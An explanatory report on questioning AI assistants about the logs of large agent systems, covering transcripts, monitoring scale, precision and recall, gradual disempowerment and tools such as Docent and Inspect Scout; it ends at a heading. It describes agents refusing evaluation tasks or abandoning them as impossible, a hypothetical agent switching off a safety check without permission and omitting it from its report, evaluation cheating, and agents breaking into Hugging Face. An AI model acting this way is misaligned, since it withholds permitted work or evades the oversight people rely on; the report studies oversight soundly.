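# Using AI assistants to question the records of large AI agent systems

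## What do AI agents leave on record, and why can nobody read it all?

Large AI agent systems produce more text than anyone can read. One proposed way for people to follow what these systems do is to ask AI assistants about their records. In this report, an agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. It can search the web, run code, edit files or send email, and it decides what to do next based on each result. An assistant is an AI system that reads agents' records and answers people's questions about them. The same language model can serve in either role.

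Clark (2026), in *Should bosses be paid less for managing AI bots?*, cites a McKinsey figure that 40 per cent of companies with revenue of a billion dollars or more use AI agents widely, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Conventional programs tend to crash or show an error message when they fail. Agents, Clark notes, often go wrong with no outward sign, so anyone who wants to know what an agent did has to check the record.

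### What a transcript contains

A transcript is the ordered record of one agent's run. It typically contains the initial instruction, the agent's comments, its tool calls and their results, according to *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a post from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models. Some transcripts also include the model's reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. In the invented excerpt below, agent A repairs a sales report.

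| Line | Time | Kind of entry | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:02 | Instruction | Find out why last night's sales report has no figures for Norway, and repair it. |
| 2 | 09:00:09 | Reasoning | The report draws on the orders table. Check whether yesterday's Norwegian rows exist. |
| 3 | 09:00:11 | Tool call | Count yesterday's orders where country = Norway |
| 4 | 09:00:12 | Tool result | 0 |
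| 5 | 09:00:20 | Reasoning | The import probably failed. Another agent can deal with that. |
| 6 | 09:00:21 | Tool call | Start agent B: "Check last night's import for Norway and fix it." |
| 7 | 09:14:40 | Tool result | Agent B: "Import fixed, 1,212 rows loaded." |
| 8 | 09:14:52 | Comment | The Norwegian figures are back. The cause was a failed import. |

A's closing comment is true, but line 7 is the only record of B's work in A's transcript. Suppose B found that a check for duplicate orders had rejected the file, and loaded the rows by turning the check off. That step would appear in B's transcript, but someone who read all of A's would not learn about it.

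Both transcripts are logs. A log is any stored record of what an agent or its environment did. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) counts prompts, model responses, terminal commands, timestamps, token usage and error codes as logs. The import program's own error file is also a log, though no agent wrote it. A trace is a set of linked log entries that follow one piece of work across several agents or services. Here, a trace would link line 6 of A's transcript to B's run, and B's run to the database setting that B changed.

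Work often moves between agents, and without traces it is hard to follow. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) describes a system called Intent that lays work out as a graph of tasks, some of which block others, and gives agents specialist roles, such as a code reviewer that never saw the discussion behind the code. An agent that has run for a long time can brief a new one and then stop, which leaves a single job spread over two transcripts. The agents also keep specifications and research notes in a shared space and edit them as they work, so part of the record may be in documents that don't belong to any single agent's run.

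A score is a poor substitute for these records. When the AI Security Institute ran agents built on nine models through 71 hacking exercises, the pass rates showed how often the agents failed but not why. The transcripts showed that one agent had refused the task in 10 per cent of its attempts, and that several others often gave up on hard tasks. An agent that refuses a task may well have the skill to do it, even if its score suggests otherwise.

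### How delegation shrinks the share a person sees

Agents usually delegate work as A did, by using a tool that starts another agent with a written instruction. That agent returns a short report. B can delegate in the same way, and so can any agent that B starts.

Suppose that every agent passes work to *b* others (the branching factor) and that this goes on for *d* levels below the agent to which a person gave the task (the depth). The number of agents is then

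1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ.

With *b* = 5 and *d* = 2, there are 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 agents. If each makes 40 decisions, a person who reads the top agent's full transcript sees 40 of 1,240, or 3.2 per cent. Adding one more level brings the count to 156 agents and the share down to 0.64 per cent. At the original depth, with ten helpers each instead of five, there are 111 agents and the share is 0.9 per cent. With both changes, there are 1,111 agents and the person sees fewer than one decision in a thousand. If every agent makes the same number of decisions, the share is one divided by the number of agents, so each new level cuts it by a factor of roughly *b*.

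Estimates of how many agents one person can follow are low. Brian Elliott, a former executive at Google and Slack, told Clark that he has learnt to run no more than two or three at once. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, puts the limit at perhaps fewer than ten and concludes that the law should forbid large swarms of agents. These figures are impressions and may be far off, but even a person who could keep up with fifty agents would see under 5 per cent of what 1,111 of them decided.

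The tree is simpler than real systems, where agents also pass work to others at their own level. Counting decisions also gives choosing a file name the same weight as removing a safeguard. The head of a firm with 1,111 employees sees very little of what they decide, usually without disaster. Seeing only a small share of decisions does harm when important steps happen far from the top and the reports sent up leave them out, as B's report did.

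### How much there is to read

Real deployments are already far larger than the worked example. The fullest public figures come from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 statement by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If each person closely supervised ten agents, 3,000 people would have to be on duty day and night. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that the agents made more than a billion decisions that month. Reviewing each decision for one second would take about 278,000 hours, or 139 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year.

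Software does nearly all of that review. An automatic monitor screens every action before it happens, and in August it blocked more than 21,000 decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' activity afterwards. According to Mint, it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most urgent cases reach a person.

Individual transcripts have grown as well. When the research organisation Transluce released a tool for analysing them, it said agents were hard to oversee because a single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. (A token, the unit in which language models read and write, is about three quarters of an English word.) Agents have since taken on longer jobs. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that the model Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours,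 according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, using about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long.

Reading those 1,300 would take one person about 98 working years, assuming they average 3 million tokens each. That average is a guess, though it fits the investigators' description. It gives a total of 3.9 billion tokens, or about 2.9 billion words, which would take 195,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute, a normal speed for prose.

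A single transcript would take 150 hours to read. Wijk and two colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices. If all three had spent eight hours a day only reading, they would have read for 144 hours in total, not quite enough to finish one transcript.

The estimate could be too low, because code and machine output take longer to read than prose and some of the text makes sense only next to another agent's transcript, or too high, because a practised reader skips a lot of repetitive output. Even if nine tenths of the text were safe to skip, the rest would take about ten working years to read, far too long for an investigation that has to report within weeks. Wijk and colleagues judged that, given the amount of data, a similar investigation without AI help would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had.

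Records can be much larger than their 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI says that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, which noted that nobody had yet verified the proof independently, the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens. That averages 13 million tokens per agent, not counting anything the agents only read. Reading everything they wrote at the same speed would take 3,250 working years.

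The obvious remedy is to read a sample, as Dubois and colleagues recommend. To get more from the reading, they sensibly suggest reading only the start and end of some transcripts, looking at five turns on either side of an interesting moment, and picking out runs that succeeded suspiciously fast. A random sample shows common behaviour well but is less reliable for rare behaviour, which is often what people most want to know about. If one transcript in a thousand contains a serious misstep, a random sample of 100 has a less than 10 per cent chance of including at least one. For a 95 per cent chance, somebody would have to read about 3,000.

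### What it means to question an assistant

The alternative is to have a model read the records and answer questions about them. In the sales report example, a manager asks an assistant with access to all the logs why the Norwegian figures went missing and what brought them back. The assistant explains that a duplicate check had rejected the file and that agent B had switched the check off. The manager then drills down, which means moving from a summary to the records it is based on. She opens the entry in B's transcript and sees the command. She can now ask a better question than her first one, which is whether any other agent has switched off a check this month.

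"Questioning an assistant about logs" means this loop of asking, receiving an explanation, opening the evidence and asking again. The assistant answers at the level of detail the person needs, and she reads the original records only when something important depends on them. If the answer points to B's command, she can confirm the answer in a minute; otherwise, she has to trust it or look for the command herself.

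Dubois and colleagues call the practice direct querying and say it helps a researcher build intuition about particular cases and form hypotheses. It can cover a single transcript (where did this agent go wrong?) or a whole collection (what changed after a certain date?). For firm evidence, they want systematic statistical analysis as well. The manager's last question, "Has any other agent done this?", shows why. One good example is enough for a yes, but a trustworthy no, or a count, requires a sweep, in which a model answers one fixed question about every transcript in the collection. The result then depends on how often the model is wrong.

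### Precision, recall and base rate

A hypothetical example helps explain the standard terms for those errors. In a collection of 100,000 transcripts, 100 show an agent switching off a check without permission. The base rate, meaning how common the behaviour is among all the records, is one in a thousand. A model searches the collection and correctly flags 90 of the 100 real cases, but it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other transcripts.

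| | Agent switched off a check | Agent did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of real cases that the sweep flagged, here 90 out of 100, or 90 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are real cases, here 90 out of 1,089, or about 8 per cent. A model that finds 90 per cent of the real cases and clears 99 per cent of the other transcripts seems very accurate, but about eleven in twelve of the transcripts it flags are false alarms.

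Precision is low here because the behaviour is rare. If 10,000 of the 100,000 transcripts had contained it, the same model with the same error rates would have correctly flagged 9,000 transcripts and wrongly flagged 900, for a precision of 91 per cent. Testing a model on a collection where misconduct is common can therefore overstate its precision where misconduct is rare.

True base rates are seldom known. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring flags between one and two cases per 1,000. The true rate is lower if most of those flags are false alarms, and higher if the monitoring misses many real cases.

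Precision is fairly easy to estimate, since someone can open a few hundred flagged transcripts and count the real cases. Recall is much harder to estimate. In the example, the ten missed cases are among the 98,911 transcripts that the sweep didn't flag, and a random sample of 1,000 of those would contain, on average, only 0.1 missed cases.

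## Can people understand a system they cannot read?

Nobody can read everything a large agent system records, but some people who build AI assistants believe humans can still understand such systems. Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched Transluce on that belief in October 2024. Their founding letter compares a person to an explorer in a vast cavern. Teams of AI agents map the crevices, which lets the explorer sense the cavern's overall shape, its parts and how they fit together.

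### The case for assistants

Applied to the logs of agent systems, the case rests on five premises:

1. The records contain what people need to know.
2. Machines can read more whenever somebody pays for more computing power.
3. People need only a small part of the detail.
4. People can check an answer by drilling down to the records behind it.
5. The assistants are competent and honest.

Transluce's founders argue for some of these and take others for granted. They discuss reading at length. In their letter, they complain that the study of AI depends on researchers' manual labour, and propose training AI agents to work through the data and explain it. Schwettmann (2025) says in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that specialised oversight agents can keep pace with AI systems as those systems improve. This is plausible as far as volume is concerned. One collection of transcripts in Docent,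 Transluce's analysis tool, can hold 400 million tokens, which would take one person ten working years to read, but many copies of a model can divide the reading. However, more computing power also means more agents to watch. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, thinks oversight is falling behind.

Steinhardt points out that many questions about AI systems have answers that are hard to find but much easier to confirm. Finding a case where a coding assistant slips malware into a user's program takes a long search, but once somebody has found one, a competent programmer can see the malware in the code. So people can check what an assistant reports, and developers can train assistants on large numbers of confirmed finds, much as they have trained models on mathematics problems.

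Checking the assistant's claims against the transcripts works well for claims that something happened and less well for claims about causes. If the assistant says that the duplicate check kept out the Norwegian orders, the command in agent B's transcript proves only that B switched the check off. To test the cause, somebody has to load the same file with the check on and see whether the import fails. Steinhardt recommends experiments like this, which vary the suspected cause to see whether the effect changes, and also test rival explanations. Repeating two weeks of work by a thousand agents is much harder than repeating an import, and the effort needed to check causes may grow faster than the systems do.

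Steinhardt cites a 2024 result as evidence that developers can build good overseers without waiting for better general models. Transluce trained a small model, based on Llama-8B, to describe what makes individual neurons in a language model fire. It outperformed GPT-4, which was probably more than ten times as large. The task was unusually convenient because anybody can check a description by using it to predict when the neuron will fire. Even there, Steinhardt concedes, the model was probably gaining some of its score by writing descriptions that suited the scoring method. There is no comparable way to check an answer to a question such as "why did these agents stop reporting errors?"

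He has less to offer on honesty. He suggests that overseers can be much smaller than the most advanced models, and so are less likely to develop strange tendencies. That is a reason for hope, but he gives no evidence for it. One reader objected that his argument seems to assume that agents are not trying to fool their overseers.

Questioning the records is enough only if the records are adequate. Transluce's founders don't seem to rely fully on that assumption, since they also want to study models' internal activity and training data. Schwettmann's talk describes "investigator agents", which search for situations that would make a model misbehave. Searching for failures that have not happened yet would be unnecessary if the logs held everything people needed to know.

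Arithmetic gives some support to the remaining assumption, that people need little of the detail. The system of 1,111 agents has one at the top, ten below it, a hundred below those and a thousand at the bottom. If one page summarises each group of ten, a person can get from the top to any bottom agent's transcript by reading three pages. But she will only go there if all three pages mention what matters in that transcript. If each page has a 90 per cent chance of including an important fact from the level below, the fact has a 0.9³ chance of reaching the top, or about 73 per cent. In more than a quarter of cases, she would see no reason to look further. An assistant can skip the summaries and search the bottom transcripts directly, but then she has to know what to ask.

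### Could people be well informed and still lose control?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think that people could lose their influence even if all five premises hold. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well today partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people. A state that lives on its citizens' taxes has to keep those citizens productive, and it needs human officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. As AI takes over the work, this dependence disappears. Much of the deliberate steering loses its force too, because a strike puts little pressure on an employer that no longer needs the strikers. Competition speeds up the change, since firms that insist on strict human oversight fall behind those that don't.

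The drift can happen even if no AI system disobeys. Kulveit and colleagues write that it can happen while each system follows its own local goals.

A company might require human sign-off at 24 points in its operations. Each month its agents propose dropping one. The manager asks her assistant why, and it answers, correctly, that this sign-off delays orders by a day and changes one decision in a thousand. She reads the evidence, agrees, and approves. After two years there are no sign-offs left. She understood each step and had a good reason for it, but she never decided that people should stop having a say in how the company runs.

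Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that people would understand what was happening. They write that AI labour may be too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee closely, and that a review of AI decisions in government "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition". They do not oppose such tools, and their remedies include both requirements that people be able to understand AI output and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests.

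Critics reply that somebody would ask an AI assistant. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, points out that a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the dominant states. If AI systems reliably do what their owners intend, those people will have truthful assistants to warn them that their course leads to disaster. They will want to keep their power, and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. Most other people might still lose out, since the owners of capital would collect nearly all the income. The notes therefore treat extreme concentration of power among humans as the more likely danger. They put the chance that everybody loses power despite well-behaved AI at about a tenth of the chance of either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, but present this figure as a guess.

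The same disagreement came up in online discussion of the paper. One critic argued that people would ask AI advisers where a proposed way of running an organisation would lead, and would choose another if the advisers said it would leave humans powerless. The critic added that letting AI make the decisions is fine as long as humans still control what happens to the profits, and that a selfish owner has good reason to delegate the work but no reason to give away the company. A defender of the paper replied with a thought experiment in which two teams of humans and AI systems compete. The humans in team A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Those in team B ask for the same, on condition that the humans stay in charge. Team A wins because it accepted no such condition, but its humans are no longer in charge, so good advice would not have saved either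 team.

The thought experiment assumes that staying in charge puts a team at enough of a disadvantage to lose the contest. If the disadvantage is small, or if the teams can agree to accept it together, team B survives. Defenders of the paper can point to climate change, where detailed and widely accepted scientific advice has not produced enough joint action.

Who has the better adviser also matters. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) argues that giving everybody a personal AI representative would help a little, but that companies and states could afford stronger ones. Somebody who sues a large company today faces expensive human lawyers. In future, that person's cheap model might face the most powerful one available. A regulator who uses a modest assistant to question a company's logs could be at the same disadvantage.

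*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to construct a more convincing version of the danger it doubts, in which people come to prefer AI systems that play down long-term risks. They take warnings as attacks on their status and ignore rigorous studies showing that their systems reason badly. The systems remain accurate wherever users can verify the answer. Drilling down would then not protect users, and might harm them, because each answer they confirmed would increase their trust in the answers that nobody can confirm.

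Both sides argue from scenarios and have almost no data. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) adds that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Both sides allow that truthful assistants could warn people, but they disagree about whether people who are warned could bear the consequences of acting. The critics' optimism also depends heavily on the assistants being honest, which is the least supported premise in the case for assistants.

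### What would count as understanding?

After her session with the assistant, the manager in the sales report example can say why the Norwegian figures went missing, but she may not understand the explanation. According to *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* (Khalifa, Islam and colleagues, 2022), nearly all philosophers agree that a person can have an accurate explanation without understanding it, for instance by memorising it. Such a person can't reason with what she has learnt.

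The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2016 that understanding why something is so takes more than a correct belief about the reason. The person must also be able to explain how the reason leads to the result, work out the result from the reason, and do the same in similar cases.

A little more detail about the sales report shows the difference. Suppose the duplicate check rejects any file containing an order number already in the table, and Norway's shops have just installed new till software that restarted the numbering from 1.

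| Ability | Question | Answer from somebody who understands |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | What will happen tonight with the check switched back on? | The import will fail again, because the new numbers still match old ones. |
| Answer a what-if question | Would the file have loaded if the software had put an "N" before each number? | Yes, because no number would have matched. |
| Locate a cause | Danish orders vanish next month. Where should we look first? | At whether Denmark's shops have changed their software. |
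| Notice a surprise | Swedish shops installed the same software last week, and their orders loaded normally. | That is odd. Either Sweden's numbering didn't restart or the explanation is wrong. |

A manager who has only accepted the assistant's explanation can't answer any of these questions. She could ask the assistant the first three and might well get good answers. The Swedish case is harder to delegate because nothing went wrong there. She has no reason to ask about it unless she already has an idea of what should have happened.

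Accepting testimony is often reasonable, even from machines. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. They used a computer to check more cases than a mathematician could work through by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that nobody could survey such a proof as a whole, and that anyone who accepted it was relying in part on something like an experiment. Mathematicians now accept the theorem, but a long list of cases gives them little sense of why it is true.

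That kind of trust is less justified for agent systems. Each case in the four-colour proof has a definite right answer, and other people can write their own programs to check it. Whether any of a thousand agents acted against a company's interests is a matter of judgement, and the agents may behave differently on a second run.

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if she doesn't know all the steps that matter to its result. The opacity is essential if human limits mean that she never could know them all. By this definition, a system of 1,111 busy agents will remain opaque to its manager however good her assistant is. The assistant can show her any step she picks, but she doesn't have time to take them all in, so any understanding she has must leave most of them out.

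For many purposes, that doesn't matter. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* distinguishes functional understanding, which is knowing how to operate a device, from mechanistic understanding, which is knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who asks "how does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker doesn't want to hear about short-range radio waves. Similarly, a manager mostly needs to know what her agents will do when she gives them an instruction. She can ignore most of the mechanism, but she does need to know that agent B decided to switch off the check, because that determines whether future reports count some orders twice.

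### Why people overrate what they understand

The manager can't tell whether she understands the system just by asking herself. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that people can be wrong about whether they understand something. He adds that luck can undermine understanding, as it can undermine knowledge. If the assistant misreads a log but happens to name the right cause, the manager has a true explanation but no good grounds for believing it, and it feels the same to her as a well-founded one.

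In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil measured how much people overestimate their understanding of mechanisms. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants learned to use a seven-point scale and rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they wrote the explanations. Participants overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

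Zips are very different from agent systems, and these people rated their own understanding before anyone had explained anything to them. An explanation may make the problem worse. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* reports that learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when they have just had something explained. They assume that because they follow what they can observe, they also understand the underlying mechanism. *The Flatland Fallacy* describes a related bias, in which a simple explanation leaves people feeling that they understand something complex. AI assistants could encourage both biases, since a good assistant routinely gives short, clear explanations of complex things.

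People may also count whatever they can easily look up as their own knowledge. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that doing this with search engines and AI systems contributes to the illusion of understanding. The essay predicts, but does not show, that misplaced confidence will grow as access gets easier. It also cautions that non-experts' broader tendency to overrate their skills is partly a statistical effect, regression to the mean, and that researchers disagree about how much of the tendency this explains.

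Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett applied the idea to research done with AI in a 2024 article in *Nature*. Alongside the illusion of explanatory depth, they described an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists believe they are testing every plausible hypothesis but are testing only those that suit their AI tools. Scientists may also assume the tools are objective and overlook the standpoint built into them. Messeri and Crockett were describing risks and did not measure how often scientists fall for these illusions. The point about breadth applies directly to agent logs. A manager who gets a good answer to each of her 30 questions may feel that she has examined the whole system, when she has examined only the parts that she thought to ask about and that the logs covered.

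Making people write out their explanations, as Rozenblit and Keil did, is an easy partial remedy. A manager who has to set down, step by step, how the Norwegian orders went missing will probably find the gaps in her account. If the account is complete and fluent but false, she will need to test it in a way that could prove her wrong. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, accepts that scientific explanations are always incomplete and recommends tools that expose their limits, such as preregistration, in which researchers record their predictions or plans before they see the data.

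### A test for managers

A manager can test her understanding of a system by predicting how it will respond to a change. She questions the assistant for as long as she likes and then closes it. Someone changes one instruction to the agents, and before anyone runs the system, she writes down what she expects to happen and how likely she thinks it is. Steinhardt proposes a similar test for assistants, based on whether people can accurately answer probing questions about a system after a session with one. Changing an instruction makes the questions harder because no log contains the answer yet, so she can't rely on memory.

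Suppose the new instruction requires every sales report to go out by 08:00. The manager estimates a 10 per cent chance that some agent will switch off a check to meet the deadline. Agents act differently from run to run, so the company runs a copy of the system 20 times, with no access to real customers or data. In 16 of the runs, an agent switches off a check.

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), squares it, and averages the result over all the runs. A lower score is better. Hers is

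(16 × 0.9² + 4 × 0.1²) ÷ 20 = 0.65.

She had a clear picture of the system, but she scored worse than somebody who knows nothing and always answers "50 per cent", which would score 0.25. A forecast of 80 per cent would have scored 0.16.

A manager could miss one question through bad luck, so a fair test needs several dozen, with changes to budgets, permissions and goals as well as deadlines. It also needs comparison groups. If managers who never used the assistant do just as well, either the questions were too easy or the sessions taught nothing. If managers who spent the same time reading a few raw transcripts do better, the company should reconsider how it uses the assistant. The assistant should also make its own forecasts. If it predicts well and the manager doesn't, the manager hasn't gained the assistant's understanding of the system.

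The test is as likely to miss rare events as a small random sample of transcripts, so a manager could pass it without knowing about the failure that would hurt her most. Investigator agents like those Schwettmann describes could search for the instructions most likely to make the system fail, and the manager would then have to predict how the system would respond to them.

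## How does an AI assistant get from logs to an answer?

A manager who asks an assistant "why do these agents fail?" might get back a page of prose with links to the logs. The assistant produces this page by querying a database, calling a model hundreds or thousands of times and merging the results. A mistake at any of these stages can end up in the prose, where it looks the same as the correct statements.

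Two tools for analysing agent logs are Docent, made by Transluce, and Inspect Scout, which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built with the developer Meridian Labs. According to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, Scout can analyse thousands of transcripts in parallel and has ready-made checks, such as for agents that refuse a task or call tools they don't have. Dubois and colleagues use Scout to illustrate a seven-step method: define the purpose, organise the logs, read some of them, narrow the question, build an automatic check, validate it against human judgement, and use the results.

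### Queries first, then reading

Suppose the company in the sales report example ran 4,000 reporting jobs last month, and 600 of them produced wrong totals. The assistant loads all 4,000 transcripts into a database, with the date, country, model and outcome of each run. Dubois and colleagues discard incomplete runs at this stage. That makes sense when comparing models, but the manager may be asking about runs that stopped halfway, so the assistant should tell her about any it removes.

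A database query can answer part of her question without anyone reading the logs. It can count failures by country or by day, and it returns the same result every time. If 400 of the 600 failures happened in Norway in the week after the shops changed their till software, she already has a strong lead.

A model then reads the failed runs. Transluce explains that in Docent, a query returns a table and each row becomes one model call. Here that means 600 calls, each with one transcript and the same instructions. The instructions include a rubric, a set of written criteria for deciding whether a transcript shows a given behaviour. For "the agent switched off a safeguard", a rubric would list the settings that count as safeguards, specify whether switching one off with permission counts, and give examples that do and don't qualify.

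Dubois and colleagues advise asking the model to explain its reasoning before giving its verdict, and to cite the lines that support it, because models sometimes report things that are plainly not in the transcript. The final report can then link to those lines, which makes it a grounded answer, one where each claim points to records that the reader can open and check.

Dubois and colleagues first tried a keyword search, which is much cheaper than 600 model calls. Their agents had scored unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises in which the agent has to find a hidden string, the "flag". In a few transcripts, agents declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found some of these cases but missed clear refusals worded differently. So they wrote a rubric with four categories, from an earnest attempt to a persistent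 refusal, and tried it on ten transcripts, then on twenty. At first the model sometimes carried on with the hacking exercise instead of classifying the transcript, so they clarified the instructions.

With Docent, the manager can give her question to a coding agent, which writes the whole plan as a short program. She can choose to approve each reading step before it runs. The plan is worth reading because it shows how the coding agent interpreted her question. If the plan counts only crashes as failures, it will miss every report that went out on time with the wrong totals.

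### What gets lost between the calls

If the 600 failed transcripts average 50,000 tokens each, they come to 30 million tokens, far too many for a single model call. Models also tend to miss things in the middle of long inputs, so Dubois and colleagues recommend also splitting up individual long transcripts. They didn't split them in their own example, which makes sense because an agent may refuse at first and then do the task, and a model that saw only the beginning would classify the run as a refusal.

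After 600 calls, the assistant has 600 short findings. Docent can put them into a single row of a table, so that one last model call receives them all together and groups them by cause. If each finding is 100 tokens long, the input to that call is 60,000 tokens, or 0.2 per cent of the original text. The last call can't recover anything the earlier calls left out.

The most serious loss from reading transcripts separately is the connections between them. In the sales report example, only B's transcript shows that B switched off the duplicate check. A week later, a third agent's transcript shows a stock forecast that is too high for no apparent reason. A model that reads either transcript on its own has no reason to mention the other. If a trace links the two, or somebody suspects a link, the assistant can write a query that puts both transcripts in the same row. The model then has a longer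 text to read and may miss more in the middle of it.

Merging also depends on wording. Three findings might describe the same cause as "repeated order numbers", "a rejected import" and "the new tills". The last model call may count these as three causes, or it may group them under "import problems" with an unrelated server fault. A cause that appears in only three findings may be left out of the summary.

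The counts in the final report are another weak point, because models are unreliable at counting through long texts. A safer design uses the merging call only to propose categories. A second round of 600 calls assigns each failure to a category, and the database counts them. Docent supports this by letting the category names from one step serve as the permitted answers in the next. The second round roughly doubles the number of calls, but a figure like "412 of 600 failures" then comes from a query that anyone can rerun. The categories should include "other", as Dubois and colleagues suggest, so that the model doesn't force an unfamiliar failure into a familiar group. If 150 failures end up in "other", the assistant hasn't yet explained why the agents fail.

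### How well do the models' verdicts match people's?

To validate their refusal check, Dubois and colleagues compared its verdicts with a researcher's own labels on 400 samples. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*).

It is close to 1 only if both are high. The check scored 0.998 on whether an agent had refused, and it chose the right one of the four categories 99 per cent of the time. (The paper is unclear about which model earned these scores. It names GPT-5 as the model under test and then gives results for Claude Sonnet 4.)

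When they reviewed the results, they still found a gap in the rubric. Some agents had given up, claiming that the exercise was impossible or that its software was broken, and the rubric didn't mention such cases. They widened "indirect refusal" to cover agents that abandon a task as unsolvable, so an agent that correctly reports a broken exercise could now count as refusing it. Even a high F1 score can't show that the categories are right, because it measures only how well the model agrees with the labels.

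Judging whether a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) is at fault for an agent's failure is harder than recognising a refusal. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had models make this judgement in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They used τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. Under their rubric, the model first checks that the run failed, that the agent kept to the airline's policy and that it did what the customer wanted. If all three hold, the model looks for a fault in the test, such as an answer key that contradicts the policy.

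The researchers checked the 50 tasks by hand and judged 25 to be flawed. They compared their labels with the models' findings and with those of a team at Amazon that had reviewed the benchmark separately.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |
| Amazon team | 24 | 83% | 80% |

The models found nearly all the flawed tasks but also flagged many sound ones. The measured recall may be too high, because Kirgis and colleagues ran the models before doing their own checks, and the models' results could have influenced those checks. The human labels are also open to dispute, since the two teams of people disagreed about 9 of the 50 tasks.

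Kirgis and colleagues counted a task as passed only if an agent succeeded in all five attempts. Removing the 25 tasks judged flawed raised the average score across 13 models from 20.8 to 40 per cent. Removing any 25 tasks that agents nearly always fail would have a similar effect, so the new figure is only as reliable as the evidence that these tasks are flawed. The Amazon team's list supports that verdict for 20 of them.

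One objection to using models to judge agents is that the models' judgments also need checking. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a fixed text is far easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. Their reply is convincing for detecting refusals, but less so for deciding who was at fault, because they found that a third of GPT-5's flags for this were wrong.

### Revising the rubric

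Rubrics improve when people read the model's mistakes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, built its own tool to search old transcripts for cheating. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how the team began with deliberately crude criteria, such as flagging every internet search. Staff then read the flagged transcripts and tightened the wording. They preferred false alarms at this stage because they could see and remove those, but might never learn about a kind of cheating the tool missed.

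The staff also found that the models lacked information that a human reviewer would have wanted. The models struggled to tell from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded, so CAISI supplied the result. They also kept mistaking legitimate solutions for cheating, but became much more reliable once they could see the intended solution. CAISI had several models judge the same transcripts, and when the models disagreed, the rule they were applying was often unclear. The manager's assistant would likewise need to know that the company allows agents to switch off the duplicate check during stocktaking. Otherwise, it will report every stocktake as a breach.

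Repeated revision can fit a rubric too closely to the cases people read. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend testing the final version on human labels that were not used in the revision. Dubois and colleagues also recommend validating the check again after switching models, since two models may apply the same rubric differently.

Most of the people publishing this evidence are connected to the tools. Kirgis's co-authors include Steinhardt of Transluce and several members of UK AISI, and CAISI reports in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it contributed to the seven-step method and helped shape Scout's features. These researchers are open about errors, but outsiders have done little testing.

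### What the pipeline has found

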